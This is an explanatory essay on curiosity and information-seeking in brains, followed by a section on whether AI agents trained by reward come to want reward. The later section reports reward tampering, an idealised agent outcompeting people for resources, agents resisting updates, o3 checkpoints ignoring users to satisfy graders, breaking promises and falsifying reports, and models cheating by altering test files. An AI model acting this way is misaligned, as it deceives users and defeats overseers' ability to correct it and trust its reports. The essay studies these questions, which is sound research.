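Iigaya and colleagues also tested people. Fourteen heterosexual men could choose to find out immediately whether they would see a picture of a female model, which they did half the time. They had no preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but preferred to know when it was 20 or 40 seconds. In a second experiment, 31 people had no preference at waits of up to 10 seconds and again preferred to know at 20 and 40.

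In the model that fitted best, people dreaded missing the picture about as much as they savoured getting it. The dread was concentrated closer to the outcome, so it roughly cancelled the savouring in short waits and mattered less in long ones. But if people find uncertainty unpleasant, they should also want early news more when the wait is longer, because they have more discomfort to avoid. A reward for information predicts the same if the outcome also counts as information, because discounting makes learning late worth less. None of the models that Iigaya and colleagues compared with their own included such a reward.

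Brain recordings have not settled the matter either. *The value of what's to come* (2020) reports brain scans in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the value of anticipation during the wait, separately from expected reward. But *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) reports electrical signals at the scalp that fit both savouring and a reward for information.

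### Experiments that separate the explanations

Li and colleagues separated the wish for certainty from the wish for good news. Two monkeys first saw a picture signaling a 0, 50 or 100% chance of juice. They could then reveal a second, covered picture by keeping their eyes on it, and this picture showed for certain whether juice was coming. At 0 and 100%, the second picture added no information, but the monkeys revealed it more often at 100%. At 50%, they revealed it more often than the average of their rates at 0 and 100%, as expected if they also wanted to resolve uncertainty. Both monkeys showed both effects, though one cared more about uncertainty and the other more about good news.

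The balance also seems to differ between species. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons don't seek a clear signal that predicts only bad outcomes, although it would reduce their uncertainty as much as a signal for good ones. Rats chose the informative option even when no conspicuous signal preceded food.

*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured the value of information by letting 565 people trade money for it and four monkeys trade juice for it. People gave up an average of 1 cent per trial for useless information, about 17% of what an offer was worth. One monkey gave up a similar share of its juice.

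Most of the people avoided risk and most of the monkeys sought it, yet both groups gave up more for information when the reward was more uncertain. This is evidence against the idea that information is attractive because good news counts for more than bad news. If that were so, people who like information about risky rewards should also tend to like risk. Uncertainty explains only part of what people paid, because they gave up 1.06 cents for news of an uncertain reward and still gave up 0.72 cents when the reward was already certain. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that these people wanted confirmation that they would get their money.

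The experiment also tested how people and monkeys measure uncertainty. For example, one gamble might give 0 or 10 with equal probability, while another gives 0 a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 10 a quarter of the time. Learning the result of the second gamble provides more information in the mathematical sense (1.5 bits against 1) because there are more possible results. But its results are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 3.5 against 5. Both species gave up more to learn the results of gambles like the first, so they seem to care about how far the result might be from the average, and not just how many bits they will learn.

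Savouring less easily explains why people seek news about something that is already over. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, had 38 people in a brain scanner pump up a virtual balloon. Each pump added points, but a balloon that burst earned nothing. After winning, people could find out how much further the balloon would have stretched, though they sometimes had to wait a few seconds to do so. They chose to find out 52% of the time, although they nearly always learned that they could have won more, and they felt worse afterwards. Activity in the caudate, part of the striatum, was higher when they chose to find out.

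Players had no coming reward to savour, and relief from uncertainty would normally make people feel better. The result fits Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking, since people wanted information they did not enjoy. However, the information had some use, because seeing many balloons' limits could help a player learn how far balloons usually stretch, even though each limit was random.

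Monkeys sometimes create uncertainty. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026), macaques played a kind of hide-and-seek on a touchscreen, with no food or drink as a reward. They could press buttons to make a puppet appear, and some buttons made its location more predictable than others. The monkeys tended to choose moderately unpredictable buttons. An animal that only wanted to avoid uncertainty would have chosen the most predictable one.

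### Paying not to know

Some people refuse medical test results because they fear bad news, and investors check their portfolios more often when they expect to have made money. A reward for information can't explain this by itself, because it would make people want bad news too. Dread can explain it, since a person who learns of a loss early has longer to dread it.

In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020) tested whether dopamine affects such choices. They gave 116 people L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, and another 116 a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received which. The participants then invested in a simulated stock market. On each of 200 trials, they saw whether the market had gone up or down and could bid up to 99 pence to learn what their own shares were worth, or to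 avoid learning it. They could not use the information to change their investments.

People who took the placebo paid for information on an average of 71 trials and paid to avoid it on 28. The averages were nearly the same for people on the drug, at 73 and 28. If extra dopamine simply made all information more rewarding, people on the drug should have paid for it more often or paid more, but they did neither.

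L-DOPA weakened the effect of good and bad prospects on people's bids for information. With the placebo, bids were about 1.9 pence higher after the market rose than after it fell. With L-DOPA, the difference was about 0.4 pence, too small to distinguish from zero. The drug mainly affected bids for information about losses. People on L-DOPA offered more the larger the likely loss, while people on the placebo did not. Both groups had the same expectations about their shares, so the drug hadn't just made people more optimistic.

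The evidence for this change is modest, because a difference at least this large between the groups would arise about 3% of the time if the drug had no effect. The experiment also doesn't test what the brief dopamine bursts in Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys do, because L-DOPA raises dopamine for an hour or more. The review *Active information sampling in health and disease* (2025) reports that drugs acting on dopamine have generally had no significant effect on how much information people gather. It interprets the L-DOPA result as a sign that dopamine matters mainly when the news is pleasant or unpleasant.

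### Brain areas that anticipate news

The dopamine response to a target is brief, but an animal may have to stay interested until the information arrives. In *A neural network for information seeking*, White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019) looked for neurons that could sustain this interest. They recorded from three connected areas in monkeys: the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and parts of the striatum and pallidum, which belong to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

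In one experiment, a monkey saw pictures that meant it had a 50% chance of getting juice three seconds later. After some pictures, a coloured signal revealed the outcome one second later. After others, the signal was meaningless, and the monkey found out only when the juice came or didn't. Of 154 neurons that responded to uncertainty, 65 changed their activity in advance of the informative signal. When the signal was meaningless, many of these neurons built up their activity later, before the juice was due. They were anticipating the moment when the monkey would find out, because neurons that anticipated only the uncertain juice would have behaved the same way during the first second in both cases.

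The monkeys' gaze followed a similar pattern. Just before an informative signal, the monkeys looked more at a picture that meant an even chance of juice than at one that meant certain juice. Activity in the network changed before their eyes moved, so it was not just a response to what they were looking at.

To test whether the network helps cause this behaviour, White and colleagues used a task in which the monkey had to look at a picture to turn it into a signal. Monkeys normally looked sooner if the signal would be informative. In 17 sessions, the researchers injected the striatum or the pallidum on one side of the brain with a drug that silences neurons. This reduced the monkeys' bias towards informative pictures on the opposite side of the screen, while 26 control sessions showed no such effect. Silencing the striatum made monkeys slower to look at informative pictures, and silencing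 the pallidum made them quicker to look at uninformative ones. A general loss of motivation would not produce both results.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues identified the lateral habenula as a place where the values of information and juice might be combined. This small brain structure influences dopamine neurons, and its own neurons fire more when things are worse than expected. Many of them tracked the total value of an offer, including the juice, the information and how early the news would come. When the researchers applied a weak current there while a monkey was looking at the second of two offers, the monkey became less likely to choose that offer. The effect was equivalent to reducing the juice in the offer by 0.16 ml for one monkey and 0.04 ml for the other.

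At least in monkeys with long practice at trading information for juice, this is evidence for the kind of common scale that Hayden and Niv doubt the brain usually uses. Other brain areas represent information and reward more separately. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, 2026) reports that about 20% of the neurons Bussell and colleagues recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex behaved differently when a mouse expected information, and that the pattern for the value of information differed from that for the amount of water.

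### Information in active inference

Active inference, the theory in which Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston treat setpoints as expectations, has a formula that includes both information and other goals. An agent scores each plan $\pi$ by adding two quantities:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(s\mid o)\,\Vert\,Q(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(o)\big]$$

The first term is the *expected information gain*. $Q(s)$ is the agent's belief about the hidden state of the world before an observation $o$, $Q(s\mid o)$ is its belief afterwards, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the belief changes. The second term is the expected fit with the agent's preferences, where $P(o)$ is high for outcomes it prefers. The *expected free energy* is the score with its sign reversed, and the agent chooses the plan that minimizes it.

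Suppose an agent assigns a $P$ of 0.8 to finding the prize and 0.2 to finding an empty box. In base-2 logarithms, these outcomes are worth −0.32 and −2.32. Opening a box at random has an expected fit of −1.32, and first reading a note that says where the prize is raises it to −0.32. Both plans provide 1 bit of information, since opening either box also reveals where the prize was. The advantage of reading the note is therefore entirely instrumental.

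The same arithmetic has trouble explaining the monkeys' preference for early news. Suppose the big drink has a $P$ of 0.8 and the small one 0.2. Both targets lead to the same drinks, so the expected fit is −1.32 either way. Both also bring 1 bit of information, the informative target when the shape appears and the random target when the water arrives. If the agent counts only what it newly learns at each step, both plans score −0.32 and it has no reason to prefer early news. It would prefer the informative target if it planned only as far as the shape, or gave more weight to early information, but the formula doesn't require either. Counting bits also doesn't explain why people and monkeys give up more for news about widely spread rewards.

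A more general objection is that $P$ builds in the agent's goal as a belief. A monkey that gets small drinks half the time has good evidence that the chance of a big one is 0.5. If $P$ were an ordinary belief, the monkey should lower its probability of a big drink from 0.8 to 0.5, and it would then no longer prefer big drinks. To keep wanting them, it has to keep "expecting" them whatever happens, so $P$ looks like a preference that has been labeled a belief. One can also turn any reward function into such a belief by making $P(o)$ proportional to $2^{r(o)}$. The expected fit is then the expected reward minus a constant.

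Defenders can reply that $P$ was never meant as a forecast, and that evolution could have fixed it for things like body temperature. They can add that the formula measures knowledge and preferred outcomes on one scale. But how much information a preferred outcome is worth depends on how strong the modeller makes the preference. If $P$ gives a big drink a probability of 0.8 and a small one 0.2, the big drink is worth 2 bits more. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is worth 6.6 bits more. The theory therefore needs a separate account of where preferences come from, just as reinforcement learning needs one for reward.

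## Does an agent trained by reward come to want reward?

Programmers choose the reward used to train an agent, but the agent may not come to want either that reward or what it was given for. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If an agent adopted its training reward as its goal, programmers could align it by specifying that reward well. An agent that doesn't adopt it might want something else even when the reward is perfect.

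A trainer could teach a cleaning robot by pressing a button that sends it a reward of 1 whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot might come to want the rubbish in the bin, the reward signal, or something else that always accompanied both, such as a clear floor. Here, an agent wants something if it represents that thing and chooses actions because it expects them to bring it about. During training, all three wants lead to the same behaviour. If the robot could later press the button itself or sweep the rubbish under a rug, its behaviour would depend on which of them it had.

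### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes an agent's tendencies and need not be what the agent aims at. Turner's main claim is that training probably won't normally produce *reward optimisers*, agents that reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A person like this would rather have the brain's reward signal for eating pizza than the pizza. A 2023 note limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't require the agent to plan.

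In a simple method of this kind, the robot has a number $\theta_a$ for each action $a$, and chooses actions with larger numbers more often:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

After taking action $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it changes the numbers by

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\, r\,(1-\pi(a)), \qquad \theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b - \eta\, r\,\pi(b)$$

where $b$ is any other action and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A positive reward makes the action just taken more likely. Reward determines how much the numbers change, but nothing in the policy has to represent it.

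Suppose the robot can bin the rubbish for a reward of 1 or press the button itself for a reward of 100, and starts with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing. Over 1,000 attempts, there is a 99.9% chance that it never presses, and then the reward of 100 has no effect on what it learns. But with a learning rate of 0.1, a single press would raise the chance of another to about 99.8%. Turner accepts that an early press could do this, and recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict how pressing would change it.

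The argument also applies to the thoughts behind actions. When somebody eats pizza with friends, reward strengthens the thoughts that led them to do it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger instead, and they would come to care more about reward. But Turner sees no more reason to expect a robot to start with thoughts about reward than with thoughts about the blue wall of the room it is cleaning. Once the robot wants rubbish in the bin, it has a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is.

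Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it as such. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always comes with it. If the robot gets a reward only when rubbish goes in the bin, training favours a robot that wants rubbish in the bin as much as it favours one that wants reward.

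This shows that wanting reward doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but not that it is unlikely. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees with its basic point but still considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely. Turner concedes that some people seem to care about reward for its own sake. He also concedes that if an agent learns many different tasks, all of them might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only one strengthens its thoughts about rubbish. Nor does the essay analyse language models, which learn from a huge amount of text before they are trained with reward. That text includes discussions of reward and of how people train AI, so such a model can already think about reward when its reward training begins.

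### A planner that investigates its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an idealised planning agent. This agent has to learn what its goal is, and treats its observations, including its rewards, as information about the goal.

If the cleaning robot were such an agent, two hypotheses about its goal would fit all of its training. The bin hypothesis is that its goal is to get rubbish into the bin, and the signal hypothesis is that its goal is for the reward signal to be sent. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the signal hypothesis, because the agent can observe what satisfies people only through the signals they send.

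A planner also has a reason to test the two hypotheses. Suppose binning rubbish earns 0.8 per step on average. If the robot sends itself the signal instead, it will earn 1 per step on the signal hypothesis and nothing on the bin hypothesis. With 1,000 steps left, the robot loses 0.8 by trying this once if the bin hypothesis is right, but it can earn 1,000 instead of 800 if the signal hypothesis is right. The test is therefore worth running if the robot gives the signal hypothesis a probability above about 0.4%. When the robot runs the test, it receives the reward even though the rubbish is still on the floor.

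The robot would then want to make sure the signal keeps coming. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the paper's most alarming conclusion, that under certain assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

Only some planners have a reason to tamper with their reward, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study which ones in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*. Suppose the robot could rewrite its reward function to give a reward of 100 for doing nothing. This plan is excellent if the robot judges it by the reward it would receive afterwards, but worth 0 if the robot judges it by its present reward function, because no rubbish reaches the bin.

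The argument for wireheading applies only to an agent that plans for whatever its rewards seem to indicate, takes the signal hypothesis seriously, can test it easily, and can control the signal. The agents in Turner's argument don't plan this way, because reward changes them but they don't treat it as evidence about a goal. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, would maximise reward, because it is defined to do so. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which kind of agent real systems will resemble. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out that programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, combine learned tendencies with a search that maximises reward directly, and expects AI systems to develop in this direction.

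Training on varied tasks might push an agent towards reward even if nobody builds in a search. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that narrow motives help little in unfamiliar situations, so if the agent can work out what earns reward there, training will strengthen a more general motive to seek it. For example, if an agent trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a tendency to bin rubbish helps with only one of them, while a tendency to find out what earns reward and do it helps with all of them.

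But an agent with a different general motive, wanting to do what its instructions intend, would also do well on all 100 tasks if the rewards matched the instructions. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a few narrower motives may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward function. The argument from variety is therefore strongest when the rewards are flawed in many different ways, because an agent then has to follow the rewards rather than the intentions behind them to get the highest score.

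### Byrnes's account of learned desires

Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that plans, but usually not for reward. The agent has a model of the world, but it can't look up the reward for a plan it is only considering, so it relies on predictions learned from rewards it has already received.

Byrnes divides this agent into two parts. One is a planner that can have desires but starts with none. The other is an updating rule, which he pictures as a little demon that edits the planner's desires. Like the temporal-difference rule, it makes corrections in response to prediction errors. The rule doesn't understand the world or know what caused the reward. It might just change how desirable the planner finds whatever it is thinking about at the time.

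The planner and the rule together behave like a system that maximises reward, because the rule keeps adjusting the planner's desires towards what brings reward. But the planner itself pursues the things it desires, such as food or friendship. It will want the reward signal only if the rule has made the idea of that signal desirable.

Byrnes gives several reasons why an agent trained by reward may not come to want reward, or may want it only weakly. If the learning rule mostly gives credit to what came just before the reward, the reward signal comes too late to get credit. The rule may also favour simple sensations over abstract ideas. And it stops working once the planner can predict the reward, which is the same effect as blocking in rats. For example, a child learns early that sweets are rewarding. Years later, they learn that sweets cause certain signals in the brain, but the sweets already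 predict the reward, so no prediction error is left to make the idea of those signals desirable.

Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, a desire for more reward when other things are equal, from a *strong* one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. Nearly everyone likes to feel good but also cares about other things. He sees this as roughly what his account predicts, though he doubts that pleasure is the same as the reward signal.

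A planner that understands its situation may also have desires about the updating rule. Byrnes wouldn't mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An artificial planner could similarly resist updates to protect its current desires, including updates that would make it care only about reward. It could also come to approve of the updates, which Byrnes considers part of *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction.

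In a more elaborate version, the planner learns to predict particular results of a plan, such as how much food it will bring. A simpler system then combines these predictions according to the body's present needs to set the plan's desirability, which the rule no longer edits directly. A plan to eat appeals to a hungry person but loses its appeal after a big meal, without any new learning. This would help explain why rats that have eaten their fill of one food quickly become less interested in it.

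Byrnes describes an agent that learns what predicts reward, as do Cohen and colleagues, but the two agents learn differently. Cohen and colleagues' agent considers every hypothesis that fits its experience, and tests the signal hypothesis because doing so might bring more reward. Byrnes's updating rule credits the first idea that predicts reward well, which leaves no error to correct. This protection against wanting the signal could fail if the planner ever sent itself the signal, because the reward would be larger than predicted and the rule would make sending it more desirable. The better the planner's learned desires anticipate such rewards before it receives them, the more it will resemble Cohen and colleagues' agent.

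### Declining an addictive drug

A woman who has never taken a certain addictive drug can decline it even though she knows it would produce a very strong reward signal in her brain. Turner uses drugs to show that real learning differs from methods that are mathematically guaranteed to find the best policy. In value iteration, one such method, value spreads back from a large reward through every step that leads to it. If people learned this way, they would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug.

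On Byrnes's account, knowing about the reward isn't enough to make the woman want the drug. The updating rule works on rewards she has received, and she has received none from the drug. She may also foresee that it would make her care less about her children, and decline in order to prevent this. (De Font-Reaulx would say instead that she treats the drug's signal as misleading evidence about what is valuable.)

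However, refusing the drug is compatible with both accounts, because an agent that planned for total reward might refuse it too. Suppose the drug brings a reward of 50 today and a reward of -1 every day from tomorrow on, through illness and lost opportunities. If the woman discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per day, the losses add up to 99 and she should decline. With a factor of 0.9, they add up to only 9 and she should accept.

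A better test is to compare her before and after she first takes the drug. If she is a pure reward planner and already had an accurate idea of how strong the reward and the downsides would be, taking it shouldn't change her plans, except where she now needs it to avoid feeling ill. On Byrnes's account, she will start to want the drug because the updating rule has now responded to an actual reward. That fits the way people become addicted by taking drugs and not by reading about them. A defender of the reward planner can reply that nobody knows how strong the reward is until they have felt it, so her first dose would give her information as well as reward.

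People aren't indifferent to reward either. Turner suspects that most people, unless very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. If so, they have at least the weak drive that Byrnes describes.

### Different motives with the same behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to compare these possibilities. They treat an AI's behaviour as the result of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that the pattern's own actions lead training to strengthen it. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

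| Motive | How it earns reward in training | What it may lead to afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting reward, or something close to it | The agent does whatever earns reward | It probably goes on following similar incentives |
| Wanting something in the distant future | The agent earns reward so that developers will keep and use it | It seeks power to bring about its long-term goal |
| A mixture of narrower wants, such as passing tests | Each earns reward in the situations where it applies | It depends on the mixture |

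The goal the developers intended is not on the list unless the reward is perfect. For example, if some of the tests are wrong, an agent that wants only to write correct programs will earn less reward than one that also wants to pass those tests.

Reward can't separate motives that produce the same behaviour, so other influences, which Mallen and Shlegeris call *implicit priors*, must determine which one the agent learns. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to store than a long list of narrow ones. Narrow motives may be faster to use, because the agent doesn't have to reason about what will earn reward. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. Training is never perfect, so the final motives may not earn the maximum reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward,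 so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text.

These considerations support different answers, and nobody has measured how strong each is. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out reflection. An AI may change its motives by thinking about them, and this could matter more than selection during training.

An AI's motive matters in practice. An AI that wants something developers can easily provide may pose little danger if they provide it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this strategy to satisfying hunger. It might work for an AI that wants a high score, but not for one that wants to reshape the distant future. Developers can try to tell some motives apart by credibly offering a high reward for useless behaviour. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, an agent that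 wants reward will take the offer even if it knows that developers will afterwards train the tendency away, while an agent that wants to keep its influence will not.

### From game agents to language models

Early evidence came from a simple game agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. It was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend. The result supports the claim that a correct reward doesn't determine what an agent pursues. We can't learn much from it about whether agents come to want reward, since there is no sign that this agent had any concept of reward.

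Language models have an idea of reward, and some of them write about it while they reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3 model, which are versions saved at different points in a long period of reinforcement learning. This training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, but other text in the prompt showed that the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's answers, rewarded even ones. The model decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30 to 32% of cases and chose their final action to satisfy it in 39 to 42%.

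What a model writes is an imperfect guide to why it acts, so researchers also look at activity inside the network. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. They also report that Anthropic's researchers could use the internal activity of Claude Fable 5 to distinguish tasks that were easier to cheat on from tasks that were harder to cheat on, and that this distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

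So these representations affect what the model does. But they represent graders and opportunities to cheat, which is not quite the same as expecting reward. An agent can also use such information without wanting reward for its own sake, just as a student may think about the examiner because she wants to become a doctor.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. When the grader rewards what users want, such a model acts the same as one that serves its users. To tell the two apart, the researchers tested whether a model would act differently if it believed that its grader rewarded something else.

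They therefore wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the two disagreed. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. They trained one copy of a model on each set and counted how often each copy used comprehensions. If $R_1$ is the rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and $R_2$ the rate when the users do, the measure is

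$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms make changes comparable across different starting points, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as one from 90% to about 93%.

The documents need to give the parties conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, they described only one party's preference, and models guessed that others shared it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards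 the grader.

They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, using three features of coding style and 14 kinds of coding task. On average, the checkpoints sided more with the grader as training progressed, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at following whatever the documents described.

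In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
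|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

This comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. When the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, although the documents said the leadership wanted it done. But the model may have favoured honesty partly for its own sake. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. The model also had no opportunity to take control of the reward signal, so the experiment doesn't show wireheading.

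It also doesn't show that the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal. The model might also have learned a habit of doing what graders reward, the way a rat keeps pressing a lever without wanting the food. Such a habit would have to be flexible, though, because the documents described preferences the model had not seen in training.

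The evidence that sensitivity to the grader increased comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints that had received no safety training. It doesn't show how strongly released models want to satisfy a grader. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Still, most of these problems affect every checkpoint, so they don't easily explain the increase.

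### Training that rewards cheating

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, for example by altering the tests a program has to pass. It doesn't by itself show that a model wants reward, because the model may only have learned a particular trick.

Højmark and colleagues also used their method to test whether models that learn to cheat on coding tests learn something more general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave them two models that had learned to pass such tests by changing the test files. On short Python tasks, they measured how far each model's use of comprehensions shifted in the grader's favour, averaged across the three conflicts that involved the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the ordinary version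 and 15 in the one that had learned to cheat. The documents never mentioned test files being changed, so the models seem to have learned more than how to change them. The much smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 suggests that the result depends on the model and on how thoroughly it learns to cheat.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether a model that first learns a rule against cheating will keep it. They taught a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, a short constitution with rules never to game an evaluation, to be honest, to avoid harm, to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. They included the last two rules because the model didn't already have those preferences, which made them easy to measure. They trained the model first on fictional documents about the constitution, then on examples of good answers, and finally with rewards for following it. By the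 end of training, the model almost always chose the cheeses the constitution favoured.

They then trained the model on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and evaluated it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Without the constitution, the model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it did not reduce the cheating. Giving a reason for the constitution's rules also made little difference.

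But the models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model on very different tasks, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counted words like "grateful". The rule had much less effect than before in situations like those where cheating had been rewarded, but it kept some of its effect elsewhere. This looks more like the mixture of narrower motives that Mallen and Shlegeris describe than like a single desire for reward, since a model with that desire could easily have earned reward on a thank-you note whose scoring rule it knew. Byrnes's account would also predict this result, because an updating rule changes only the desires that are active when the reward comes.

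Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that rewarding models for cheating also makes them behave worse on different kinds of tasks. One explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as its target. Another is that it comes to see itself as the kind of system that breaks rules, in which case it need not want reward.

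What the model has been told about cheating also seems to matter. In *inoculation prompting*, developers change the training instructions to permit the behaviour that the reward encourages. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the wider bad behaviour, though it can still leave undesirable effects. The model can therefore learn different things from the same cheating and the same reward, as Turner would expect if reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. However, Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which documents that described cheating as acceptable did not prevent the wider bad behaviour once the model had learned to cheat.
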